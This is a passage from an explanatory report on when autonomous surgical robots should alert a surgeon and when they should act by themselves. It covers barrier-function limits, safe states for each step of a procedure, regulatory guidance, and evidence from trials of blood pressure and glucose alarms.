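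If the control program keeps requesting full speed, the gap shrinks as *h*₀e^(−*γt*), where *h*₀ is the gap at the start. In theory it never reaches zero, but the approach is slower. With *γ* = 1, closing the gap from 50 millimetres to 1 takes 3.9 seconds, compared with about one second at a constant 50 millimetres per second.

A higher *γ* would save time but requires an arm that responds faster. With an arm as slow to respond as Yee and colleagues', the tip overshoots the wall if *γ* is much above 1 per second. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the arm follows its commands closely, and Empleo and colleagues set the same condition for their suturing robot. That robot's boundary is an ellipsoid around the working area. It switches on when the robot begins a stitch and prevents the robot from jerking the needle and tearing the tissue.

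The rule also works for force if *h* is the gap between the current pull and the limit. With a limit of 4 newtons and *γ* = 1, the pull may grow by up to 2 newtons per second when it is at 2 newtons, but by only 0.5 newtons per second when it is at 3.5. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) mentions earlier work that limits forces in robotic surgery with filters of this type, which change the user's command as little as possible.

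The rule must also account for moving tissue, which can close the gap while the robot stands still. If an artery moves toward the tip at speed *w*, the rule becomes *v* ≤ *γh* − *w*. With the artery 5 millimetres away and approaching at 10 millimetres per second, the right side is −5, so the arm must back away at 5 millimetres per second or faster. It can do this only if the software measures the artery's movement and the arm has room behind it.

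Boundaries have not always held in tests. In *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019), a tool strayed 5.27 millimetres from the plane that an older method was supposed to enforce, which is a large error for surgery on a small child. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025), on removing growths from the lining of the gut, warns that virtual fixtures lack formal guarantees and that their formulas often change abruptly at the boundary.

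A boundary also protects only what the designer included. *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (2018) describes five simulated runs in which two instruments worked in a narrow space. Without constraints, the instruments hit each other and the edges of the workspace. When the software constrained only the shafts, they stopped colliding, but the moving tool still hit the edges. The full set of constraints prevented every collision, but made the tool follow the planned path less accurately.

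A designer must also decide what happens if the program keeps pushing against the boundary. In the non-medical system described in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the filter alone would hold the tool at the boundary for as long as the operator pushed, so the system returns the arm to its starting position after almost any further push there. It also discards the operator's last command and stays paused until the operator authorises it again. An autonomous surgical robot needs some rule of this kind, since repeated attempts to cross a boundary suggest that its plan is wrong. It should probably alert the surgeon at that point, because otherwise the filter could hide the fault.

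### Devices that already act by themselves

Some devices in routine clinical use already respond automatically. In Stryker's Mako system, a surgeon guides a saw on a robot arm to prepare a knee for an implant. The arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut, and the saw switches off if the blade goes past it. Smith+Nephew's hand-held cutting tools pull a spinning burr behind a guard, or slow it, when it reaches the planned surface. TSolution One, which mills the bone by itself, pauses if the bone moves, and the surgeon must then match the plan to the bone again.

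A radiation treatment machine can similarly switch off its beam when the target leaves a set region. Cameras track the patient's skin, or in some machines a scanner images the tumour itself. The beam can resume when the target returns, but if the patient has shifted, staff reposition them first.

These machines show that automatic responses can be part of routine treatment, but they have two advantages that are rare in abdominal surgery. Bone keeps its shape, so a boundary from a scan taken before the operation stays valid as long as the registration is correct. Pausing also does little damage, because a half-milled knee can be left for several minutes and a beam stops delivering radiation as soon as it is off.

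### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition that the robot can enter by itself without adding to the patient's risk. Whether holding still is safe depends on what the instrument is doing.

The liver moves by a centimetre or more as the patient breathes, so doctors who place needles in it by hand often let go between movements to let the needle swing with the organ. If a robot freezes with a rigid grip, the liver slides past the needle, which may cut the liver's surface. A loose grip is safer here, so the robot has to be able to release the needle without dropping it.

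If a robot has clamped a blood vessel, both keeping the clamp closed and opening it can cause injury. When surgeons remove a tumour from a kidney, they often clamp the kidney's artery and try to restore the flow within roughly half an hour. If the robot stops with the clamp closed, the kidney is safe for a while and then begins to suffer damage. If the robot opens the clamp, the cut surface may bleed heavily. Keeping the clamp closed is the better choice, but only to give the team time to respond, and the alert should include how long it has been closed.

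A half-finished cut may be worse than either a completed cut or none. A partly cut vessel bleeds and cannot pull back and narrow, as a fully cut vessel sometimes does. But the robot should not always complete the cut, since it may have stopped because it was cutting the wrong structure. Designers can avoid this dilemma by requiring secure clips on both sides of the vessel before any cut, so that an interruption at any point causes little bleeding.

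Retracting to the starting position, as the electrical robot does, would be disastrous if the arm's gripper were closed on the bowel. The arm would have to open the jaws and confirm that the tissue is free before withdrawing.

The right response therefore changes from one step to the next, like the force limits discussed earlier. A designer would need to specify a safe state for each of the 17 steps that SRT-H performs, and possibly different ones for the beginning and end of a step. If the software misidentifies the step, it may choose the wrong response. The designer would need to plan separately for loss of power, because a robot without power cannot carry out a planned movement. Each gripper's mechanics then determine whether it stays shut or goes slack.

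### Choosing between an alert and an action

The table below combines the lead time, whether the harm is reversible, and whether a safe state exists. A lead time of at least 9 seconds counts as long, because it is enough for about 95% of responses even with the longer median response time used earlier. Harm counts as reversible if the surgeon can repair it in the same operation without lasting effects. The table is a proposal based on this section's reasoning, and nobody has tested it in operations.

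| Lead time | Harm | Safe state | What the robot should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Reversible | Yes or no | Alert and continue | A needle slowly working loose in the gripper |
| Long | Irreversible | Yes | Alert, then enter the safe state if nobody answers | A cutting tool drifting toward a nerve |
| Long | Irreversible | No | Alert the surgeon and a second person early | A clamp nearing the end of its safe time |
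| Short | Reversible | Yes | Act, then tell the surgeon, if false responses cost little | A fast-growing pull on the bowel |
| Short | Reversible | No | Slow down and alert | A needle catching halfway through a stitch |
| Short | Irreversible | Yes | Act at once, then tell the surgeon | A bone saw about to pass the planned edge near an artery |
| Short | Irreversible | No | Leave the step to the surgeon, or redesign it | Cutting a large vessel without clips |

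In the last case, neither an alert nor an automatic response can protect the patient, so a better monitor would not help. The designer has to either slow the robot to lengthen the lead time or create a safe state, as the clips do for a cut.

For a fast-growing pull on the bowel, the choice depends on how often the robot would act for no reason. Let *q* be the precision of the monitor, *H* the cost of the harm and *c* the extra cost of a needless action compared with a needless alert. Let *A* be the share of true failures that an automatic response prevents, and *P* the share that people would prevent after an alert. Acting is better when

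*q*(*A* − *P*)*H* > (1 − *q*)*c*

With a threshold of 2.5 newtons in the earlier example, about 1 alert in 24 was true and the surgeon had a 26% chance of responding in time. An automatic release would have 2.5 seconds to work, so *A* is close to 100%. If a tear takes an hour to repair, acting saves time overall as long as each needless release adds less than about two minutes. Preventing injury to the patient is a further reason to act. But if a needless release can injure the patient as badly as a tear, by dropping the bowel onto a blade, acting is worthwhile only if this happens in fewer than about 1 in 31 needless releases. Waiting until 4 newtons to release avoids most of this problem because needless releases become very rare.

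### The case against automatic action

The most common objection to automatic stops is that some will be false alarms. A 10% false alarm rate would produce about 1.7 false alarms per operation, as estimated earlier. If the robot stopped at each one and the surgeon needed a minute to check it and let the robot resume, the stops would add less than two minutes. At a 70% false alarm rate, they would add about 12. The delay could be far longer if a stop required a full reboot, which took 25 minutes after one fault in the Hugo hernia study. Longer operations keep patients under anaesthetic for longer, and frequent stops give the team a reason to switch off the monitor.

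Stopping also forces the surgeon to take over mid-task, and the robot tends to stop when the situation is difficult. The surgeon may then respond quickly but badly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial control rooms. Automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases while depriving them of the everyday practice that would prepare them. A surgeon who has spent a year watching a robot hold tissue may be less skilled at holding it when the robot stops.

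A robot that blocks movements can also have the boundary in the wrong place. A registration error shifts the boundary, which may keep the surgeon away from tissue that needs treatment. During sudden bleeding, the surgeon may have to put an instrument through a forbidden region to press on the vessel. The surgeon therefore needs an override. A difficult override takes time, so it should probably be quick to use. Because an easy override weakens the protection, it should probably also apply to only one boundary for a short period and leave the other limits in force.

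These objections apply much more strongly to a full stop with a handover than to milder responses. Slowing down or easing a pull by a few millimetres keeps the robot working, needs no restart and causes little surprise. In most soft-tissue steps, a robot should try these responses first and stop fully only if they cannot contain the failure. Milder responses can still hide a deteriorating situation, so the surgeon should see a mark on the screen whenever such a response is active.

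### What standards and regulators require

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures to the device, and only then rely on safety information and training. For a surgical robot, this means preferring a gripper that cannot pull hard enough to tear bowel over a warning in the manual about excessive force.

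The EU's Medical Device Regulation also uses this order. It counts alarms among the protective measures and puts written warnings in the last group, so the common summary "warnings come last" is misleading for alerts. A live alert and an automatic stop are on the same level, and the order alone does not show which is better. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a protective measure introduces new risks. For an automatic stop, this means examining what happens to the needle, the clamp and the unfinished cut.

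The FDA's most detailed advice on automatic responses is in its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, which covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment by themselves, such as a ventilator that changes the oxygen supply or an insulin pump that suspends delivery. The FDA advises manufacturers to plan fallback modes, which are predefined states the device enters when a sensor fails or it can no longer control the treatment safely. A device might switch to a constant rate of delivery or return control to the clinician. The guidance applies only loosely to a robot that holds the bowel, because the robot measures force rather than a vital sign, but its manufacturer still needs to plan fallback modes.

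On September 24, 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on marketing applications for surgical robots (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The 50-page document covers subjects including system stability and delay, control of instrument motion and position, software, labelling and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). Information on delay and motion control would help hospitals estimate *S*. However, the draft does not cover autonomous robots. It applies to remotely steered systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, with the console in the same operating room, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The FDA added that some of its recommendations may be relevant to autonomous systems.

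This leaves manufacturers of autonomous robots without specific advice on when to alert and when to act. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups commenting on the draft mainly asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation. Their comments do not seem to address the gap. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

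In a talk on August 4, 2026, Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office responsible for surgical devices, warned that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. Agler's slides, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026), also list automation bias and loss of situational awareness as risks. The mitigations they list are all forms of testing, such as human factors tests, animal studies and validation of the algorithm. Such tests can reveal that a surgeon has too little time to intervene, but the manufacturer must still change the design to fix the problem.

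Agler also pointed out that adding autonomy may move a device from the moderate-risk class to one that needs full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. This could discourage manufacturers from adding an automatic response when an alert alone would keep the device in the lower class. It would help to settle early whether a protective stop counts as added autonomy.

Stopping is a poor safe state for a robot treating a stroke from inside the blood vessels, because brain tissue continues to die while the clot remains. The US health research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to autonomous surgical robots, including ones that perform this treatment. Development is proceeding before the rules are settled. The FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots for December 2 and 3, 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in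 Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience to help the agency weigh benefits and risks. Medmarc reports that the programme included terminology, technical considerations and future policy.

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, including surgical robots. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, and override it. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. The requirement was due to apply to these devices from August 2, 2027, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to August 2, 2028.

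The reference to a safe state is useful because it rules out a button that merely cuts the power while a gripper is holding the bowel taut. But a surgeon needs as long to press a button as to answer an alert, so would usually press it too late to stop a sudden jump. A manufacturer would still need an automatic response for such faults.

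## Whether warnings have reduced harm to patients

None of the robot studies described so far shows that an alert changed what happened to a patient. No clinician received an alert in the Virginia experiments, and the tests of vibration and force feedback measured forces on models and in one live pig. The autonomous assistants that Colan and colleagues reviewed had not been used on patients.

A trial to test whether alerts reduce injuries to patients would have to be very large. Malfunctions of today's surgeon-controlled robots injure patients in about 0.01% of procedures. If alerts halved that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Autonomous robots may injure patients more often, but even at ten times the rate, each group would need about 47,000 operations.

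The closest evidence is indirect and comes from randomised trials of two other kinds of warning. Some anaesthetists use software that warns them of low blood pressure minutes before it happens, and many people with diabetes wear a sensor that warns them of low glucose.

### Warnings of low blood pressure

Blood pressure often falls during general anaesthesia. *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* (Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues, 2019) defines low pressure as a mean pressure in the arteries below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute, which happens in about 65% of operations. Patients with more low pressure also have more kidney and heart damage afterwards, but it is uncertain whether the low pressure causes the damage.

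An alert that sounds only once blood pressure is low gives clinicians no lead time, in the sense used for robots, and seems to achieve little. In a randomised trial with 1,598 patients, clinicians for one group received an extra on-screen alert and a pager message when systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) fell below 80 mmHg. Those patients spent no less time with low blood pressure than the others and left hospital no sooner.

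The Hypotension Prediction Index, software from Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn anaesthetists before a patient's blood pressure falls too low. It analyses the pressure wave from a catheter in an artery, scores the risk from 0 to 100, and sounds an alarm at 85. A second screen shows measurements that help the anaesthetist work out the cause, such as weak heart contractions or too little fluid.

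Two randomised trials published in 2020 tested the index and reached conflicting results. Wijnberge and colleagues ran one in Amsterdam, and Kamal Maheshwari and colleagues ran the other in the United States. Both measured how far blood pressure was below the safe level, multiplied by how long it stayed low and divided by the length of the operation. A patient whose pressure is 15 mmHg too low for 5 minutes of a two-hour operation scores 15 × 5/120, or about 0.6 mmHg.

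| | Amsterdam trial | American trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 completed the trial | 214 |
| Treatment protocol | A flowchart | A more complex flowchart |
| Response to alerts | Researchers asked for action within 2 minutes | About half of the alerts led to no treatment |
| Median score with the index | 0.10 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Median score without it | 0.44 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |

In the Amsterdam trial, patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. The American trial found no difference.

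Both trials attached a treatment protocol to the alert, so having a protocol cannot explain the gap. A better explanation is how consistently clinicians followed it. In Amsterdam a researcher stayed in the operating room throughout, which probably made an alert hard to ignore. Maheshwari and colleagues suggested that their clinicians had too little warning, found the protocol too complicated or ignored the alerts. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2025), Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues likewise note that the index has generally reduced low pressure in trials as long as clinicians acted on enough of the alarms.

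Missed responses can explain only part of this result. If clinicians treated half the alerts, we would expect about half the benefit, but the American trial found none. Its patients had little low blood pressure to begin with. Their median score without the index was already close to the score that Amsterdam's patients reached with it, so even perfect responses could have helped little.

The Amsterdam result also reflects the combined effect of the alert, the extra measurements, the flowchart and an observer. Together they reduced low blood pressure in one hospital, but the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the alert. A hospital that installed the software without the observer might get results closer to the American ones.

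Clearer alerts may raise the response rate. In *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance*, Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues (2025) tested alerts that name the likely cause of an impending drop in blood pressure, and clinicians followed them 77.1% of the time. This was a feasibility study in different hospitals from the American trial, so the two response rates are only loosely comparable. The result fits the earlier argument that a robot's alert should name the problem and, where it is safe, a remedy.

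### Whether the prediction beats the pressure reading

Critics argue that the index does little more than repeat the current blood pressure. According to the review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, the index's developers used information about the outcome to select their training data, so the software mostly learned that a patient whose pressure is already fairly low is likely to have low pressure soon. In 100 patients, the correlation between the index and the pressure at the same moment was 0.99, where 1 would mean that the two always rank moments in the same order. If the critics are right, an anaesthetist could get the same warning by setting the ordinary pressure alarm a little higher.

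Rellum and colleagues tested this on recordings from 91 patients, whose clinicians had not seen the index. The recordings contained 448 episodes of low pressure. The index can show an alert as soon as the score reaches 85, or a pop-up once the score has stayed there for 40 seconds.

| Alert | Average warning | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 2.59 min | 56% |
| Index at 85, immediate | 2.39 min | 31% |
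| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.75 min | 32% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.23 min | 27% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.52 min | 20% |

All of these alerts missed between about 1% and 3% of episodes.

The index's pop-up has much better precision than any pressure alarm clinicians can set today, and it gives a similar amount of warning. But the immediate index alert has almost the same precision as a pressure alarm at 70 mmHg, so the improvement seems to come from the pop-up's 40-second wait. When Rellum and colleagues added the same wait to the pressure alarms, the differences between the two methods largely disappeared. The critics therefore appear to be right about the prediction, although the pop-up is still a better alert than the pressure alarms on most monitors.

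This solution would rarely be possible with a robot, because forty seconds is nearly three times the longest average lead time in the robot experiments, which was 14.4 seconds before a dropped block.

Rellum and colleagues also tried extending the recent trend in a straight line, as the time-to-violation formula does for robots. They added the change in pressure over the past few minutes to the current pressure to predict the pressure the same number of minutes ahead. With a five-minute interval, this method missed 95.9% of the episodes, and only about 1 alert in 320 was correct. Blood pressure changes direction too often for a five-minute trend to continue. A pull on the bowel that rises and falls with the patient's breathing would cause the same problem if the monitor predicted more than a second or two ahead.

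The warning times also suggest that the instructions in the Amsterdam trial may have left too little time for treatment to work. If the average warning is 2.59 minutes and the anaesthetist acts after two, about 35 seconds remain, but a drug injected into a vein may need about a minute to raise blood pressure. Many responses within the requested time would then come too late to prevent low pressure, though they could still make it shorter and milder.

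### Less low pressure, but no fewer complications

In trials since 2020, the index has not reduced complications. In the largest, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (2025), Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues randomly assigned patients at 28 hospitals to treatment guided by the index or to usual care, and analysed 917 of them. All the hospitals had experience with the software.

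| Outcome | With the index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Received drugs to raise blood pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |

Chance could easily explain the first three differences but not the fourth, so the index did change what anaesthetists did. Because the trial did not record blood pressure during the operations or how often anaesthetists followed the protocol, it cannot show whether the alerts failed to prevent low blood pressure or prevented it without helping the patients.

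The trial was also too small to exclude a useful effect. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but fewer patients than expected had the injury. The results are compatible with anything from 46% less kidney injury to 49% more.

Pooling the trials adds some precision, but less than it seems to. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. The index cut the time with low blood pressure by an average of 20.5 minutes, but had no clear effect on kidney injury, complications, deaths or length of stay. The figures for complications come from 1,310 patients, about 70% of whom were in the 28-hospital trial. The figures for blood pressure come from the seven smaller trials,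 where clinicians knew which patients had the index. The evidence that the index reduces low pressure therefore comes largely from different patients than the evidence that it does not reduce complications.

According to *Year in Review 2025*, Habicher and colleagues randomly assigned 150 lung surgery patients, and those in the index group had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure. Kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without, which is too few cases to show much about whether the index prevents kidney injury. Edwards Lifesciences also sponsored a randomised trial, which its *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* lists as terminated with 407 patients. The listing gives neither a reason nor results, so the published trials may not include all the evidence.

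Better evidence on the link between low pressure and harm comes from a trial that did not use alerts during surgery. Veelo's *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* reports on the PRETREAT trial of 3,247 patients. Half had usual care. For the others, anaesthetists aimed for a mean pressure of at least 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, depending on each patient's risk of low pressure. This cut exposure to low pressure by 60%, according to Critical Care Reviews. Six months later, the average disability score was 17.7 out of 100 with the higher targets and 18.2 with usual care, a gap smaller than the 5 points the trial had set as the minimum that would matter to patients. None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly, and the researchers stopped the trial early because a benefit had become very unlikely. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac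 Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) covers both this trial and IMPROVE-multi, in which personalised pressure targets did not reduce complications either.

An older trial, INPRESS, had found a benefit from individual blood pressure targets. Body-wide inflammation with dysfunction of at least one organ system affected 38.1% of patients with individual targets and 51.7% of those with standard treatment. But INPRESS analysed only 292 patients, and PRETREAT was more than ten times as large. The two trials also enrolled different patients and measured different outcomes, so some high-risk patients may still benefit. For most patients, preventing moderately low blood pressure seems to make little difference.

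Acting on a false alarm can also harm patients. The retrospective study *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* found that patients having major aortic surgery with the index spent more of the operation with high blood pressure, which it links to unnecessary treatment. If clinicians treated every pop-up alert, 44% of treatments would be for a drop in blood pressure that was not coming. Similarly, a surgeon or robot could harm a patient by releasing the bowel needlessly.

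### How far the blood pressure trials apply to robots

An anaesthetist receiving a pressure alert is in much the same position as a surgeon supervising a robot. Each works in an operating room, gets a warning from software and has to choose a remedy before an abnormal reading leads to harm. The trials suggest that whether such a warning has any effect can depend on how often clinicians respond, even when they are beside the patient and have minutes to act.

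The differences mostly make the robot's task harder. The anaesthetist has over two minutes on average to respond and is already responsible for the blood pressure, whereas the surgeon may have only seconds and be cutting with another instrument. Low blood pressure is also common, occurring about once every 47 minutes in Rellum and colleagues' recordings. If it were a hundred times rarer and the number of false alarms stayed the same, the pop-up's precision would fall from 56% to about 1.2%.

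A robot's alert has better prospects in one respect. Moderately low pressure may do no harm by itself, but a torn bowel is an injury, so a patient clearly benefits if an alert prevents one. The benefit is not clear when an alert only reduces the time above a force limit, as vibration did in Marcus and colleagues' model brain. Like less time with low pressure, this could improve the readings without any benefit that patients notice.

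### Glucose alarms during sleep

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much can lower their blood glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or, rarely, death. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that sounds an alarm when glucose is low or about to be. Some also wear a pump that delivers insulin all day, and newer pumps can suspend delivery automatically when the sensor reading falls. Researchers can therefore compare an alarm alone with an alarm plus an automatic response. Agler classes both automatic insulin pumps and surgical robots with autonomous assistance as autonomous medical devices.

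Night is the hardest time for the alarm to prevent harm. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes a study of children and adults in which low glucose occurred on 8.5% of nights and lasted 81 minutes on average. Almost half of these episodes went unnoticed by both the patients and their families. People with type 1 diabetes are also less likely than others to wake when their glucose falls.

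Alarms do not reliably wake sleeping patients. In 2005 Bruce Buckingham and colleagues filmed children and teenagers who slept with an early glucose sensor. They woke to 29% of individual alarms, or 66% of alarm events when a run of alarms was counted as one event. Adults may respond more often, and current sensors are more accurate, so these figures are not estimates of today's response rate. But the review *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* still describes wearers who sleep through alarms that wake their partners.

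Glucose sensor alarms disrupt families' sleep. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* describes a survey in which about 70% of the parents and carers of children with glucose sensors rated their sleep as fairly bad or very bad. Many users say they stopped using the sensor because of alarm fatigue, so they no longer receive any of its warnings.

### What automatic suspension added

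The best comparison of an alarm with an automatic response is a 2013 trial by Richard Bergenstal and colleagues. For three months, 247 people with type 1 diabetes used an insulin pump with a glucose sensor and low-glucose alarms. For about half of them, the pump also stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours if the glucose reading fell to a set limit and the user did not respond.

Suspension reduced exposure to low glucose at night, a measure that combines depth and duration, by about 38%. Events fell from 2.2 to 1.5 per person per week. Average glucose over the three months was no worse, so the pumps did not prevent low readings simply by raising glucose overall. Four people with alarms alone had a severe episode, in which they needed someone else's help, compared with nobody with suspension. If suspension had no effect, all four would be in the alarm-only group by chance about one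 time in 15, so the trial does not establish that suspension prevents severe episodes.

Automatic suspension still left about two-thirds of the events. One likely reason is that the pump can stop new insulin but cannot remove what is already under the skin, which keeps working for hours. This delay is like the stopping time *S* of a robot arm, but far longer. Acting on a prediction lets the pump stop insulin earlier, and *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports that pumps reduce low glucose at night further when they suspend insulin for predicted as well as measured low readings.

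Automatically suspending insulin does not seem to help families sleep better. *Fear of hypoglycemia and sleep in children with type 1 diabetes* compared a pump that suspends insulin automatically with a pump used alongside a sensor that the family had to scan. By the study's measure, children woke about 25 times and their parents about 16 times with either device. An automatic response may therefore prevent harm without reducing the burden on the people who supervise it.

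A person who responds to an alarm can also repeat a correction the machine is already making, so that the combined effect is too large. Some users eat when the alarm sounds even though the pump has already suspended their insulin, and their glucose then rises too high. In the bowel example, the surgeon might slacken the gripper while the robot is also slackening it, and the bowel could drop toward the blade. The alert should therefore include what the robot is already doing, as the last stage of the alert specification above does.

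A sleeping pump user may not wake to an alert, even though there are often many minutes to respond, and a supervising surgeon who is awake may have only seconds. An automatic response helps in both cases because it does not depend on *R*. However, the pump has a better safe state, because going without insulin for two hours seldom does serious harm, whereas a robot that holds still or lets go during surgery can injure the patient. The insulin trials support giving robots an automatic response where a comparably safe state exists, but they provide no evidence for doing so in steps that lack one.

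### A study that would answer the question for robots

A convincing study would use simulated operations, because researchers cannot deliberately cause faults while operating on patients. Surgeons would cut realistic tissue with one instrument while an autonomous robot held the bowel. The researchers would introduce faults that cause a tear after 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 seconds unless someone intervenes, and would randomly assign each surgeon to one of four study groups.

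| Arm | What the surgeon receives | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | Only the normal view | Continues |
| Alert only | A sound and a mark on the gripper | Continues |
| Automatic stop | Nothing until the robot has acted | Enters the safe state for that step |
| Both | The alert, then a message that the robot is acting | Enters the safe state for that step |

The arm without an alert is essential because surgeons will notice some faults on their own. Comparing the last two arms would show whether an alert helps or, as with the pump users who eat during a suspension, interferes.

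The main outcome would be the share of faults that end without tissue injury. Injuries caused by the response itself, such as a cut from dropped bowel, must count as failures, or the groups with automatic responses would look safer than they are. Researchers should also record response times and count injuries in runs without a fault, since needless stops can cause harm there. Assessors who do not know which group each run belonged to could judge the tissue afterwards.

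Surgeons must not know when a fault is coming. After one or two faults they will watch for the next, much as test drivers do, and respond faster than they would in an operating room. Researchers should therefore analyze each surgeon's first fault separately. Before that fault, the surgeons should spend several sessions with as many false alarms as the real monitor would give. The Amsterdam trial also suggests keeping the researchers out of the room so that nobody feels pressed to answer an alert.

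The number of surgeons a study needs depends on the lead time. The estimates below use the earlier response model for the alert arm, with a median response of 2.5 seconds and 0.7 seconds for the arm to slow down. The shares without an alert are invented. Each surgeon faces one surprise fault, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Lead time | Averted without an alert | Averted with an alert | Surgeons needed in each arm |
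|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 15% | 33% | About 100 |
| 5 s | 40% | 86% | About 20 |

A study with four arms would need about 400 surgeons at the shorter lead time, probably from many hospitals, while 80 would be enough at 5 seconds. A sensible first study would use lead times of about 5 seconds, where an alert has the best chance of making a visible difference, and add shorter ones if those alerts work.

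### Testing the monitor separately

The study above measures how people respond to an alert. Testing whether the monitor rarely misses a failure doesn't require surgeons, but it does require many more failures. As calculated earlier, the monitor must detect 299 failures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. If each run takes five minutes, the test would take about 25 hours of robot time.

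A monitor can often fail this test even when its true miss rate is well below the limit. One that misses 0.5% of failures, half the permitted rate, would catch all 299 only 22% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. Researchers can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test in advance, with 473 failures if they accept one miss or 628 if they accept two. They cannot keep testing after a miss until the results are good enough, because this would raise the chance of passing a poor monitor.

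The result would apply only to the mix of failures in the test. Huang and colleagues used 320 failures of 20 types, more than the minimum, and their monitor missed 14. To show a miss rate below 1% for each type, they would have needed at least 299 failures of each type, or 5,980 in total, without a miss. Tests should concentrate on the types most likely to injure a patient and include failures that the robot produces by itself, because the monitor missed these most often.

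### What the FDA expects from human factors tests

Manufacturers already test how people use their devices as part of what the FDA calls human factors engineering. On May 28, 2026, the agency published final guidance on which human factors evidence to include in a marketing application, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*. The guidance sorts applications into three categories and gives examples of the information each should contain. It applies to medical devices in general, alongside any guidance for a specific type of device, such as the draft on surgical robots.

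Whether a manufacturer should submit test results depends partly on how complex the device's controls and displays are, its history of use, and how adequate its existing safeguards are. The manufacturer is expected to decide this using a use-related risk analysis, which lists the ways people could misuse the device and the harm that could follow. For a robot that relies on an alert to prevent a tear, the list should include a late or wrong response to the alert.

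If a change to an existing device affects a critical task but the existing safeguards still work, the manufacturer can submit a rationale with objective evidence instead of a new test. That rationale would be weak for a robot that gains autonomy. A surgeon who used to steer the gripper and now only supervises it has a different task, and the surgeon's continuous control no longer serves as a safeguard. Al-Faruque mentions no autonomous surgical robot among the guidance's new examples, which include a surgical navigation system, a continuous glucose monitor and an automatic insulin controller.

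The FDA said it generally does not expect applications received before August 1, 2026, to include the newly recommended information. Robots that reach hospitals in the next year or so may therefore have gone through review without that information.

Even a full human factors test would be narrower in scope than the four-arm study. Such tests are designed to find mistakes people make with the finished device, and they usually don't include a group without the alert. They are also small, with the FDA's 2016 advice suggesting at least 15 participants from each group of users. If all 15 surgeons responded in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (one-sided 95% bound). A manufacturer could make the test far more informative by using surprise faults with a known lead time and adding a second group of surgeons without the alert.
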